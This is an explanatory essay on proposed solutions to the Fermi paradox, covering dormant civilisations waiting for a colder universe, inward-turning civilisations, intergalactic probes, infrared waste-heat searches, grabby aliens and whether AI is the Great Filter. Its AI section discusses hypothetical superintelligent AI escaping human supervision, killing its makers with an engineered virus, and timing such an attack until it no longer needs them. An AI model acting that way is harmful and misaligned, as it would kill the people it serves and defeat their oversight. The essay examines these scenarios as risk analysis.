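Many steps in a computation can be done without erasing information. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* recounts that the physicist Charles Bennett began studying in 1973 how algorithms could use less energy by making more of their steps reversible. A reversible computer can retrace its steps, so in principle it need not give off heat. But stray heat and quantum effects will sometimes flip a bit, and correcting the error requires erasing information. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that even the best machines must erase some bits and will eventually run out of energy.

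The coldest place to send heat on a large scale will eventually be the sky. Radiation left over from the Big Bang now keeps it at about 3 K, and the expansion of the universe is cooling that radiation exponentially. The cooling has a limit, because the accelerating expansion produces its own extremely faint radiation at a constant temperature of about 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K. An amount of energy E can erase E/(kT ln 2) bits, so when we compare the same energy now and later, everything cancels except the temperatures:

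gain = T(now) / T(later) = 3 / (2.67 × 10⁻³⁰) ≈ 10³⁰

| Temperature of the sky | When, according to Sandberg and colleagues | Cost of erasing one bit | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 K | Now | 2.9 × 10⁻²³ J | 1 |
| 10⁻⁸ K | In about 270 billion years | 9.6 × 10⁻³² J | 300 million |
| 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K | In about 1.4 trillion years | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ J | 10³⁰ |

At the final temperature, the mass of the Earth, converted to energy, would power more computing than the mass of the whole observable universe would today. But a computer warms itself as it runs, and very cold objects lose heat extremely slowly. Near the final temperature, a computer the size of a supercluster of galaxies would have to pause for about 100 quadrillion years after each erasure. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10⁻⁸ K more realistic, because below that temperature quantum effects, rather than heat, cause most of the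 errors. The same energy would then power 300 million times as much computing as it would today, which is still a strong reason to wait.

### Who could afford to wait

A civilisation that waits a trillion years risks losing its resources before it can use them. Suppose it has a small chance h of losing everything in any given year. Its expected gain from waiting t years is then about 10³⁰ × e^(−ht). For t = 1.4 trillion, this is greater than 1 only if h is below about 1 in 20 billion.

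Impatience limits the wait just as danger does, because a civilisation that values next year's computing even slightly less than this year's will not wait for ever. Sandberg and colleagues answer that minds running as software could pause themselves, so that the wait would feel like an instant. Pausing would not remove the danger, since accidents and theft could still happen in the meantime. To guard against accidents, Sandberg and colleagues propose keeping many copies of everything important. A civilisation that keeps adding copies, even quite slowly, has some chance of lasting indefinitely.

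The hypothesis therefore requires a civilisation that

- matured long before humanity and spread over a large region;
- values computation about equally whenever it occurs;
- can stop its own members from waking early and spending the savings;
- can guard its resources while dormant, both from invaders and from new species that evolve among them;
- does all this without changing the sky in any way we would notice.

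Guarding allows the hypothesis to address the exception problem. Sandberg and colleagues accept that not all civilisations would choose to wait, but one that owned a large region could control the others in it, for example by using automatic guards to ban self-replicating probes. A single civilisation could then explain the silence of thousands of others, whereas one that slept without first expanding would leave its neighbours free to expand. The silence of galaxies outside its region would still require other owners who are also asleep. Sandberg and colleagues think such neighbours would be about equally strong and might leave each other alone, since an owner could threaten to destroy its resources before an invader could take them.

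The guards must also have let humans evolve. Sandberg and Ćirković, quoted in Mind Matters (2020), suggest testing the hypothesis by building self-replicating probes, since any sleepers "better stop us", though they add that this might be rather dangerous. In a forum discussion of *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, one commenter wondered why the guards would let a species get that far when they could have diverted a small asteroid towards it centuries ago. Another suggested that the sleepers might value other species a little and could spare them a tiny share of their vast wealth. That is possible, but it adds another assumption to a hypothesis that already needs many.

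### Stars left burning

Much of the universe's energy is going to waste as stars shine into empty space and gas escapes from galaxies. This is odd if a civilisation is saving that energy for later. Sandberg and colleagues examined these losses to find out which kinds of dormant civilisation are consistent with the evidence.

"That is not dead which can eternal lie" describes starlight as a minor loss, because a typical star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its lifetime. But for the Sun this is about 230 times the mass of the Earth, and by the paper's own estimate a single Earth mass could eventually power more computation than everything we can see could today. Collecting the light might not take much effort. In about 80 minutes the Sun gives off enough energy to pull Mercury apart against its own gravity, which would provide material for a Dyson sphere. The waiting civilisation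 would then need to store the energy for a trillion years, or it could take stars apart before they burned. A civilisation that wanted as much computation as possible should find one of these options worthwhile, and either would be visible.

Another problem raised in the forum discussion is why sleepers who consider starlight too trivial to save would stop an impatient rival from using it. One answer is that a rival might use far more than starlight. A rival that could turn matter entirely into energy could use up nearly 1,500 times as much of each star as the star burns by itself. But a rival that only collected starlight would deprive the sleepers of almost nothing, so they would have little reason to forbid Dyson spheres, and the hypothesis does not explain why we haven't found any.

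Other kinds of waste would count against sleepers with particular goals:

- About 2.5% of the matter that forms stars ends up in black holes, where it is no longer available as building material. The sleepers could reduce this loss by adding dust to gas clouds, so that they broke up into smaller stars. Astronomers would then see few heavy blue-white stars, but they see plenty.
- Colliding galaxies throw out stars, gas and dark matter, the unseen matter that makes up most of a galaxy's mass. Steering a galaxy clear over a billion years could give off as much light as 500 trillion Suns. Nobody has seen this happen.
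- The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. In the best case, a civilisation could haul in about 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster before it was too late, but the effort would be extremely conspicuous.

Sandberg and colleagues infer that any sleepers near us either have no interest in matter beyond their own galaxy or supercluster, or do not mind if their distant parts lose touch. The second kind could leave faraway galaxies where they are and use them there. Sandberg and colleagues also suggest looking for clusters heavier than standard cosmology predicts, or for galaxies that lose less matter than they should. These signs make the hypothesis easier to test than one about contemplative machines, which need not change anything we can see in the sky. But starlight remains a problem even for sleepers who care only about their own galaxy.

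### The case against waiting

*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) rejects the physics behind the hypothesis. It argues that a civilisation could compute now without giving up any later gain.

Erasing a random bit moves its randomness somewhere else, because under the second law of thermodynamics total entropy, the physical measure of randomness, cannot fall. Landauer's formula gives the minimum energy needed to move that randomness, as heat, into surroundings at temperature T. If the sky were the only place to put it, erasing bits would take less energy under a colder sky.

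But a computer can also put its random bits somewhere other than the sky. Anything that isn't fully disordered has room for more randomness, which Bennett and colleagues call negentropy. One bit of negentropy erases one random bit. For example, a computer can swap 1,000 random bits for the 1,000 blank bits on a memory tape, and the tape has the same capacity whether the swap happens today or in a trillion years.

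A hot object and a cold one together also have negentropy. An engine running on the difference between them can power the erasures and put the randomness into the colder object, until both are equally warm. In total it can erase

(S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

bits, where S is the pair's entropy at the start and S_max is the most it could have with the same energy. The temperature of the sky does not appear in this formula. Sandberg and colleagues had mentioned that a civilisation could pay with order instead of energy, but thought that creating an orderly store would take work unless nature had left one lying around. Bennett and colleagues reply that nature has left them everywhere. Burning stars beside cold planets are far from an even temperature, and will be for a very long time.

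Waiting does pay once a civilisation has used up all these differences. Suppose everything it owns has reached one temperature, and only the contrast with the colder sky is left to exploit. The number of bits it can erase is then

N = (C / (k ln 2)) × (r − 1 − ln r)

where C is the heat needed to warm its store by one degree, and r is the store's temperature divided by the sky's. With the store at 300 K and the sky at 3 K, r is 100 and the last bracket is about 94. If the civilisation waits until the sky is at 0.003 K, r is 100,000 and the bracket is about 99,990, so patience multiplies the result by more than 1,000. A greedy civilisation that erased all it could today, and then used each small drop in the sky's temperature as it came, would gain almost nothing after the first round. If it acted twice as often, each round would yield only a quarter as much.

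So Sandberg and colleagues are right about a universe that has already run down. Bennett and colleagues hold that a civilisation has a reason to wait only after it controls all the matter it can reach, well enough to stop heat leaking away, and has used up every difference within that matter. Even then, it could use spare matter to build a box around part of the sky's radiation and treat the box as another store. The cooling sky is therefore one more reason to seize as much matter as possible.

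Hanson's *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* adds that computing slowly saves negentropy, because the amount each operation uses falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time allowed for it. This might lead a civilisation to compute slowly, but it is a reason to start early. A civilisation would also need to be fairly active to watch for attacks and respond to them.

Sandberg confirmed that Bennett and colleagues had summarised his argument fairly, and he and his co-authors helped them by email as they turned it into a model. The three do not seem to have published a reply. They might say that no real machine is perfectly reversible, so some heat would always escape to the sky, taking energy that could have powered far more computing later. Bennett and colleagues also admit that their model leaves out complications such as the thinning of the radiation as space expands. But if leaks waste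 so much energy, a civilisation should deal with the stars before it goes dormant, because they are by far the largest leaks. Whichever side is right about the physics, a civilisation that wanted the most computation would have a reason not to leave the stars as they are.

Bennett and colleagues end with a playful exception, suggesting that a powerful civilisation might already have stored most of the universe's mass as dark matter and left a few stars shining as public art. There is no evidence for this, but it would explain how waiting civilisations could save so much mass while we still see stars burning.

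### Turning inward

The futurist John Smart argues in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012) that all sufficiently advanced civilisations disappear from view by moving into "inner space". Messerly describes this in *The “Transcension Hypothesis” and the “Fermi Paradox”* (2016) as computing at ever smaller, denser and more efficient scales, ending in something like a black hole.

Density has an advantage because signals don't have to travel as far. In the supercluster-sized civilisation that Sandberg and colleagues imagine, a message takes 326 million years to cross from one side to the other. A mind that needed all its parts to work together would do much better in a small space.

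Smart expects every civilisation to take this path because he compares a civilisation's development to the growth of an organism. Identical twins grow up much alike, even though chance affects the details. *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (Mind Matters, 2020) quotes him calling civilisations that remain in ordinary space "developmental failures" and predicting that they will be very rare. But twins resemble each other because they share genes that natural selection has refined over many generations, while civilisations around different stars share only the laws of physics. Even if these failures were very rare, the exception problem would remain.

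A civilisation can both turn inward and send probes outward. Ivliev's argument for backups applies however dense the civilisation's computers are. Sandberg told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the best protection against bad luck is probably to have several civilisations, so that if one collapses, the others can resettle its part of space. He also imagined humans living as software on solar-powered computers in part of the Sahara, but doubted that they would all stay there, because eventually someone would wonder about the material world their grandfather used to talk about.

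Denser computing would even make backups easier to send, since a whole civilisation might fit into a small probe. The civilisation would have to launch its backups before it entered a black hole, because nothing could get out afterwards.

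## AI as the Great Filter

Most of the explanations so far assume that machines could spread through the Galaxy but don't. The astronomer Michael Garrett argues in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) that AI typically brings down a technical civilisation within 200 years, before its members can live on more than one planet. If so, hardly any civilisation gets as far as building such machines, and AI is a large part of the Great Filter.

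### A race between AI and settlement

Garrett describes two kinds of disaster. In one, rival groups build AI into their weapons and let it make military decisions because it is faster than people. A clash then escalates further than anyone intended, perhaps into a nuclear war that destroys both the civilisation and its machines. The other involves artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. An ASI might improve itself too quickly for anyone to supervise. People use energy and space that it could use for computing, so it might see them as a nuisance and kill them, for example with an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that merging with machines would save people, because bodies need a lot of upkeep and an ASI would gain little from having one.

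A civilisation with self-sustaining settlements on several planets would be safer. If one fell, the others could learn from its mistakes, and they could test dangerous AI in isolated places. But Garrett expects AI to arrive first. Software can help write better software, whereas settlers face limited energy, weak materials, poor health and the problem of governing several worlds. He thinks ASI could be a few decades away, and self-sustaining settlements many decades or possibly centuries away.

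This ordering is plausible for humanity. Nobody yet lives permanently away from Earth, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has given a 50% chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by 2030. At the 2026 World Economic Forum in Davos, he said his timeline was still much the same.

In *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, the Earth scientist Craig Walton gives another reason to think that the danger peaks early. He points out that a species is most closely connected just before it leaves its planet. Afterwards, distance makes it harder for information or weapons to reach everyone.

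Garrett's claim that other civilisations will all develop AI, and will probably all misjudge its effects, is more doubtful. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) calls this too pessimistic and too dependent on our own outlook. A species with a second habitable planet nearby might settle it before building good computers. Even if an AI catastrophe were ten times as likely in any given year as the founding of a self-sustaining settlement, the settlement would still come first one time in 11.

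### Two hundred years on the air

In The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, Garrett suggests that a technological civilisation might typically last less than 100 years. That is roughly the time from 1960, when humans became able to send and receive signals between the stars, to 2040, when he estimates ASI will arrive. His paper uses 100 to 200 years.

He puts this lifetime into the Drake equation. The astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1 a year, and optimistic values for life, intelligence and technology multiply to another 0.1, so

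N = 0.01 × L

On this estimate, a lifetime of 100 to 200 years would mean only one or two civilisations in the Galaxy at a time. Garrett notes that biologists suggest far smaller values for the biological factors, which would leave the Galaxy nearly empty even if civilisations lasted much longer.

Suppose instead that the Galaxy produces civilisations much more often, at a rate of one a year. If each lasts 200 years, there are about 200 at once. The Galaxy's disc is about 100,000 light-years wide, so its area is about 7.9 billion square light-years, or 39 million for each civilisation. The typical distance between neighbours is the square root of that, about 6,300 light-years. Hardly any civilisation would last long enough for its signal to reach a neighbour, and a reply would arrive more than 12,000 years after the signal was sent.

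We could still detect civilisations that die too soon to converse with us. A civilisation that transmits for 200 years sends out a shell of radio waves 200 light-years thick, which keeps travelling after the senders have died and takes 200 years to pass any planet. If one new civilisation starts transmitting each year, about 200 of these shells are passing Earth at any moment, however far away the senders were.

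Astronomers could still miss these civilisations. Garrett says that radio leakage as weak as ours would be extremely hard to detect even from nearby stars. Stronger beams, such as military radar, carry much further, but a large radio dish covers only a tiny patch of sky at a time. If there are only a handful of senders, the dish will probably be pointing the wrong way, so he recommends instruments that cover the whole sky. The failure of radio searches is therefore consistent with his theory but only weak evidence for it, because the same searches could easily have missed 50 civilisations, the number his formula gives if each lasts 5,000 years.

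The L in the formula is also an average, so a few long-lived civilisations could raise it enormously. If 999 civilisations in 1,000 last 200 years and the other lasts a billion years, the average is about a million years. The formula then gives 10,000 civilisations in the Galaxy at once, nearly all of them old. A typical lifetime under 200 years therefore isn't enough to explain the silence.

Expansion makes the requirement stricter, because a civilisation that began to spread at any time in the past could be visible now. At Garrett's rate of one new civilisation a century, 50 million would have appeared in the last 5 billion years. For silence to be more likely than not, each must have had less than about a 1 in 70 million chance of expanding. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that gamma-ray bursts, which are enormous explosions in space, may be the closest known candidate for a filter that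 reliable, but doubts that even they are lethal enough.

### What a limit on lifetimes can show

Garrett begins with a danger and derives a lifetime. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, begin with the silence and ask how long civilisations could last without contradicting it. They suppose that the Galaxy has a million Earth-like habitable planets, and that each produces one technological civilisation during the 5 billion years for which its star can support life. A new one then appears every 5,000 years on average. If each lasts L years, the number at any time is

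N = 1,000,000 × L / 5,000,000,000 = L / 5,000

Rahvar and Rouhani take the lack of contact to mean that N is no more than 1, counting us, so L can be at most about 5,000 years. They stress that this is an upper limit and not a prediction. It also varies greatly with the assumptions:

| Habitable planets | Share that produce technology | Longest average lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | All | 500 years |
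| 1 million | All | 5,000 years |
| 100,000 | All | 50,000 years |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 5 million years |

Applying the same condition, N ≤ 1, to Garrett's formula gives a limit of 100 years. This differs from the 5,000-year limit only because the two calculations assume different rates at which civilisations arise, and neither uses any information about AI.

Rahvar and Rouhani also accept that a few civilisations could exist at once without noticing one another. If there were two, a ship travelling at a tenth of light speed would take about 200,000 years to travel between them. They conclude that only lifetimes well above 100,000 years are hard to reconcile with the silence. A civilisation could therefore last 500 times as long as Garrett expects without our knowing about it.

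Even a correct limit on L would not identify a cause. Rahvar and Rouhani list AI among many threats, including asteroids, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. Civilisations might also survive but choose not to communicate. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) gets short lifetimes without AI. If a million people could use biotechnology to end their civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any year, half of all such civilisations would be gone in about 700 years. After 56,000 years, only one in a trillion trillion would remain. The calculation assumes that nobody gets better at preventing such attacks, which is a strong assumption over that period. Dougan attributes the silence to falling birth rates. To single out AI, Garrett needs separate evidence that it is unusually deadly.

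### The machines left behind

Unlike an engineered virus, which can leave an empty planet behind, an ASI that kills a civilisation remains afterwards, and astronomers might be able to see what it does next. In a brief aside quoted in Lewis (2015), *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, Hanson wrote that the disaster behind the silence can't be an unfriendly super-AI because that "should be visible". Lewis developed this objection by arguing that an expanding AI counts as expanding life for the purposes of the Great Filter. If AI had replaced many civilisations, we should see those AIs, or they should have killed us already.

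Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper on civilisations that wait for a colder universe, reached a similar conclusion in a short post, *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*. He argued that an AI could easily colonise the universe, so the filter must stop civilisations before they build one. If AI is easy to build, humanity is already close to building it, and the filter must lie in our past. At Davos, a founder of a company building data centres in space suggested that the Fermi paradox was the strongest argument that AI would doom us. Hassabis answered that AI "can't be the reason", because otherwise we would see paperclips coming towards us or Dyson spheres around other stars.

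Garrett himself says that machines would be especially well suited to space and could spread through the Galaxy. He treats their absence as further evidence that something stops civilisations within a few centuries. That inference is reasonable if a war destroys the machines too, but in his other scenario the ASI survives and could still spread.

Suppose AI ends 99% of civilisations, 90% of the AIs responsible stay quiet, and half of the surviving civilisations expand. Of 1,000 civilisations, AI destroys 990, and 99 of the AIs become visible. Five of the ten survivors do too. In total, 104 of the 1,000 become visible, or about 10%. In general,

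visible share = k(1 − q) + (1 − k)e

where

- k is the share of civilisations that AI ends;
- q is the share of those AIs that stay quiet;
- e is the share of surviving civilisations that expand.

The table keeps e at 50%. The last column gives the largest number of civilisations for which complete silence is more likely than not.

| Civilisations that AI ends | AIs that stay quiet | Civilisations that become visible | Largest number consistent with likely silence |
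|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 10.4% | 6 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 10.0% | 6 |
| 99% | 99% | 1.5% | 46 |
| 99% | 99.99% | 0.51% | 135 |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 0.015% | About 4,600 |

Making AI deadlier does little to explain the Fermi paradox if one killer AI in ten is visible. The explanation requires AI to be almost always deadly and almost never visible. Even the last row allows only a few thousand civilisations, compared with the 50 million that Garrett's rate implies.

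Hanson (2010) argues in *Beware future filters* that, with more than 10²⁰ old stars in view, the whole filter must cut the odds by at least 20 powers of ten. If only a tenth of that, or two powers of ten, lies ahead, humanity has less than a 1% chance of spreading. The AI in the first row of the table kills 99 civilisations in 100, which accounts for only two of the 20 powers of ten, so it would explain little of the silence even though it would be a terrible danger to its makers.

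### Disasters that leave nothing behind

The simplest reply is that AI destroys itself as well as its makers. Walton thinks that either this happens or humanity is the first species to get this far, because he finds it contrived that a machine would wipe out its makers and then never expand. Garrett's nuclear war scenario fits this reply best, since such a war could also destroy the power stations and factories that AI needs.

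But a war must also kill everyone, or it may only cause a delay. Suppose the survivors of each war take 20,000 years to rebuild, and each time they have a 1% chance of getting past AI safely. In 10 million years, they would have 500 attempts, and the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Rebuilding could be harder, because the first civilisation would have used up the coal and metal ores that were easiest to reach. Still, 10 million years is a small fraction of the time available.

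Another possibility is that AI kills its makers before it can manage without them. An AI that released a deadly virus today would soon lose its electricity. Garrett thinks that ordinary AI may need its makers but that an ASI would not, so this kind of disaster has to happen after AI can kill everyone and before robots can run the power stations. An AI that planned ahead would have a good reason to wait, so the disaster would probably have to come from an accident, misuse, or a machine with poor foresight. If the dangerous period lasted 20 years, the risk would have to be about 60% each year for only one civilisation in 70 million to survive it.

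A reader of Walton's post suggested that an AI might copy its makers' skills well enough to destroy them, but still make mistakes in unfamiliar situations and break down before it got far. It could fail on its own planet, where it might have to repair itself without help. But to explain the Fermi paradox, such mistakes would have to be fatal to every copy of the AI, on nearly every planet where an AI destroyed its makers. As the reader admitted, we have no data on what a typical alien AI would be like.

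The AI might also survive and stay quiet, because it rewards itself or has no urge to expand. As the table shows, nearly all killer AIs would have to do this. The silence of the civilisations that escaped would need a separate explanation, since Ivliev's case for sending backup probes would apply to them.

A reader of Armstrong's post proposed that machines might instead expand too fast for us to see them coming. Suppose they set out from 100 million light-years away at 99% of light speed. The light from their departure would take 100 million years to reach Earth, and the machines would arrive only about a million years later. At a tenth of light speed, we would have 900 million years in which to notice them. But another reader objected that fast expansion doesn't explain why no machines have arrived already. Machines that set out from other parts of our Galaxy a million years ago would have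 been here long before humans existed.

### What the silence implies for AI on Earth

Some people see the silence as a warning that a filter may still be ahead of us, and AI is an obvious candidate because it is new, powerful and developing quickly. Others find the silence reassuring, at least about AI. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that machines with an unlimited appetite for resources are an unlikely fate for us, because we see no sign of them elsewhere. It still predicts that some unknown limit will stop humanity's growth, possibly through self-destruction.

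Lewis argues that the more confident you are that the filter lies ahead, the less you should fear an expanding AI. If the filter lay ahead, many civilisations would have reached our stage, and if their AIs tended to expand, we would see some of them. For the same reason, the more you fear an expanding AI, the more confident you should be that the filter lies behind us.

A simple calculation shows what we can infer from the silence. The middle column of the table gives invented probabilities for four possibilities. Silence is certain under the first two and almost impossible under the other two.

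| Possibility | Before looking at the sky | After finding it silent |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations are so rare that we are alone | 50% | 83% |
| They are common, but something stops nearly all of them and leaves nothing visible | 10% | 17% |
| They are common, and expanding AI replaces most of them | 20% | About 0% |
| They are common, and most survive and expand | 20% | About 0% |

Suppose also that, if we are alone, humanity is equally likely to survive and expand or to lose everything to an expanding AI. The silence then lowers both chances from 45% to 42%, because successful civilisations would be just as visible as successful machines. The chance of a disaster that leaves nothing visible rises from 10% to 17%. Such a disaster could involve AI if the machines were destroyed along with their makers or did nothing visible from afar.

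The surviving-AI objection therefore makes AI a poor explanation of the silence, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. Lewis gives an example in which a planet has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing intelligent life, and that life has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving the development of ASI. The sky would be silent, and humanity would still be in great danger. Walton similarly warns that we could be the first victims of AI. Hassabis guesses that the filter lies behind us, probably at the origin of multicellular life, but he doesn't treat this as a guarantee about the future.

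The calculation changes if expanding machines prevent new species from evolving wherever they go. People could then exist only where such machines had not reached, so we would find none in the Solar System even if they were common elsewhere. Their absence here is therefore much weaker evidence that they are rare than it seems. This effect does less to explain why we see none in distant galaxies, unless the machines all travel close to the speed of light.

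A disputed principle about observers would change the result even more. Some philosophers think we should favour a theory in proportion to the number of observers who would be in our position if it were true. Suppose there are 1,000 civilisations at our stage under the second possibility in the table, but only one under the first. The second then gets 1,000 times the weight, and its probability rises from 17% to 99.5%. On this principle, a quiet disaster almost certainly awaits us. But the same principle would have made us nearly certain, before anyone had looked, that the universe was full of civilisations. Many people consider this a good reason to reject the principle.

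### Regulation and a second home

Garrett recommends strict international regulation of AI, including military AI, and faster progress towards living on other planets. But he says effective regulation may be impossible, because governments have different priorities and may break the rules to gain an advantage, developers are spread around the world, and the technology may change faster than the law.

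These measures could be worthwhile even if AI has nothing to do with the Fermi paradox, because a danger is worth preventing if it is real on Earth. Settlements would help most against nuclear war or an engineered virus, since a journey of several months between planets makes a good quarantine. They would help less against a hostile ASI. A reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that superintelligent machines could reach a colony before its settlers did, because machines can withstand much greater acceleration.

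Garrett's two remedies may also conflict. He expects AI to be a key tool in solving the technical problems of settling other planets, so rules that slowed AI development could delay the settlements meant to protect people from it.

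## The rival explanations: we are early, or alone

Humanity may have appeared before any expanding civilisation had time to reach this part of the universe, or there may be nobody else within view. Neither explanation of the silence needs a theory about machines' goals. An explanation based on idle or deadly AI has to account for the silence better than either. That is harder if machines can travel between galaxies, because visitors could then have come from millions of galaxies instead of one.

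### Launching to other galaxies

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates what it would take to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach. It assumes that engineers will eventually be able to do whatever nature does, and that machines can take over any task people perform. An acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram, is a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for making more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg settled on a payload of 30 grams, including its AI and robot arms, but also ran the calculations for 500 tonnes, the mass of a cautious design from 1980.

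The energy would come from solar collectors made out of the planet Mercury. Machines would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface and use the power to mine the planet and to build and launch collectors, which would supply more power. If each batch took five years to put in place, the whole planet would be gone in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

The table shows how long the finished collectors would take to gather enough energy to launch probes to every galaxy within reach. The figures are for collectors that turn a third of the Sun's light into power, half of which goes into launching the probes. Each probe carries a rocket for braking, and the type of rocket limits how fast the probe can travel.

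| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in reach | Time with 30-gram payloads | Time with 500-tonne payloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

An older civilisation could have done the same to us. Probes that left 2 billion years ago at half the speed of light could have come from any of 2.6 million galaxies, and probes that left 5 billion years ago at 99% of light speed could have come from any of 388 million. If AI destroys civilisations, as Garrett suggests, it must have done so in all those galaxies before anyone launched probes. Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that it would destroy them so reliably, partly because a civilisation might launch probes only a few decades after getting dangerous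 technologies.

Dust is one of the weakest points in the design. At 99% of light speed, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the force of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

R = e^(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A is the area the probe presents to the dust, and ρ is the number of dangerous specks per unit of volume. Armstrong and Sandberg get 31 for the longest journeys and round it up to 40. But the formula is exponential, so with ten times as much dust the answer would be about 700 trillion. They also assume that a probe can fold itself into a cross-section of one square centimetre. For a 5-kilogram probe as dense as iron, that means a rod more than 6 metres long. Slower probes would be safer, because a speck would hit them with less energy.

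Direct launches would also give machines less chance to evolve. In Hanson's model, colonisation proceeds by short hops over many generations, which favours colonists who hurry. If probes fly straight to their targets, only two or three rounds of copying separate the builders from their furthest colony, so selection has few generations in which to act. A civilisation could then keep the same policy, such as staying hidden, across all its colonies. Armstrong and Sandberg think taking over the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly.

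### How few launches would fill the universe

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, asked how rare such launches must be if the universe is not full already. In his model, the share of galaxies that probes have reached is

f = 1 − e^(−X)

where X is the average number of launches that happened early enough and close enough to have reached a given galaxy by now. If we ignore the expansion of the universe and launches within the galaxy itself, then

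X = (π/3) × n × λ × u³ × T⁴

where n is the number of galaxies per unit of volume, λ is the rate of launches per galaxy, u is the speed of the probes, and T is the time since launches first became possible. The fourth power arises because each launch fills a sphere whose volume grows as the cube of time, and launches keep happening.

The universe is half full when X is 0.69 and 99.9% full when X is 6.9, so it takes only a tenfold increase in launches to go from half full to almost completely full. With probes travelling at a tenth of light speed and launches possible from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, the universe would be half full today if one galaxy in a million had ever launched any. Near light speed, one in a billion would be enough, because probes travelling ten times as fast reach about 1,000 times the volume.

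The probes in the model prevent new observers from arising wherever they go, so Kipping accepts that our existence alone is weak evidence of how full the universe is. He then applies the disputed principle that favours theories with more observers like us. If launches increase with the number of civilisations, the number of such observers is proportional to λe^(−kλ), where kλ is X. That number is greatest when X is 1 and the universe is 63% full. On this reasoning, expanding machines are probably common, but he stresses that there is no settled theory of how to reason about observers.

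Some readers of Centauri Dreams objected that such probes would not benefit their builders. That might deter most builders, but a single exception could still launch them. Another reader made the better objection that such probes may be physically impossible to build, which would explain the silence whatever the machines' goals.

### What searches for waste heat have excluded

The energy a civilisation uses ends up as heat. A civilisation that ran on most of its galaxy's starlight, which astronomers call a Type III civilisation, would make the galaxy dimmer in visible light and much brighter in the infrared. In 2014, Wright and colleagues concluded from the WISE infrared satellite's catalogue that such civilisations are very rare in the nearby universe. *The Reddest Extended Sources in WISE* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) reported that no galaxy the team could resolve in its search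 area had more than 85% of its starlight turned into waste heat. The team expected to lower this limit to 50% after checking 50 suspicious galaxies more carefully.

A civilisation that used a tenth of its galaxy's light could have escaped notice. Natural dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared, so a galaxy with a modest amount of industry is hard to tell from an ordinary dusty one. *When Galaxies Glow with Industry* (2026), a later paper from the same project, gives this as the reason the earlier limits were no tighter than about 50–80%.

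*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) uses a rule that turns a failed search into a limit on how common galaxies glowing with waste heat are. If a share f of galaxies glowed brightly enough to detect, the chance of checking N galaxies and finding none would be (1 − f)^N, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/N. After checking 10,000 galaxies without success, astronomers could therefore be 95% confident that no more than 3 in 10,000 glow that brightly. The limit applies only to the brightness and temperature they searched for.

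How warm a civilisation's machines run may depend on what it is short of. *Slysh haloes* (2026) argues that builders short of construction material would run fairly warm machines, whereas those who wanted to make a fixed store of energy last would run very cold ones. An object at 300 K shines most strongly at about 10 micrometres, which WISE could detect. At 10 K the peak is at about 290 micrometres, far beyond WISE's longest band at 22 micrometres. Submillimetre telescopes would have a better chance of finding a civilisation that computes slowly at such low temperatures.

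Astronomers have also looked for Dyson spheres around individual stars. *Project Hephaistos* (2026) describes a search of about 5 million stars that produced a few candidates, all small, cool stars with unexplained infrared light. Other astronomers suggested that the light might come from hot, dusty galaxies in the background.

The surveys are therefore strong evidence against machines that use most of a galaxy's light, at least at the temperatures searched, but very little evidence against machines that use 1% of it or operate quietly around a few stars.

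### Grabby aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) proposes a three-parameter model in which expanding civilisations already control much of the universe, but their light has mostly not reached us. The paper calls a civilisation "grabby" if it spreads in every direction at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, prevents civilisations like ours from arising there, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it.

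| Parameter | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hard steps, n | Timing of life's history on Earth | 3 to 12, with 6 as the middle value |
| How often grabby civilisations begin | Today's date | About one per million galaxies |
| Speed of expansion | No alien territory visible in the sky | More than half the speed of light |

A hard step is one that would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of getting through n of them in time T is proportional to T^n, so with six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. On the rare planets that succeed, each hard step takes about the same average time, as with the locks in Hanson's earlier example, and so does the period left over at the end. Earth will have been habitable for about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. If that remainder is typical, there were about four hard steps (5.4/1.1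 − 1). But life appeared within about 0.4 billion years of Earth becoming habitable, which suggests 12 or 13, so the estimate is rough.

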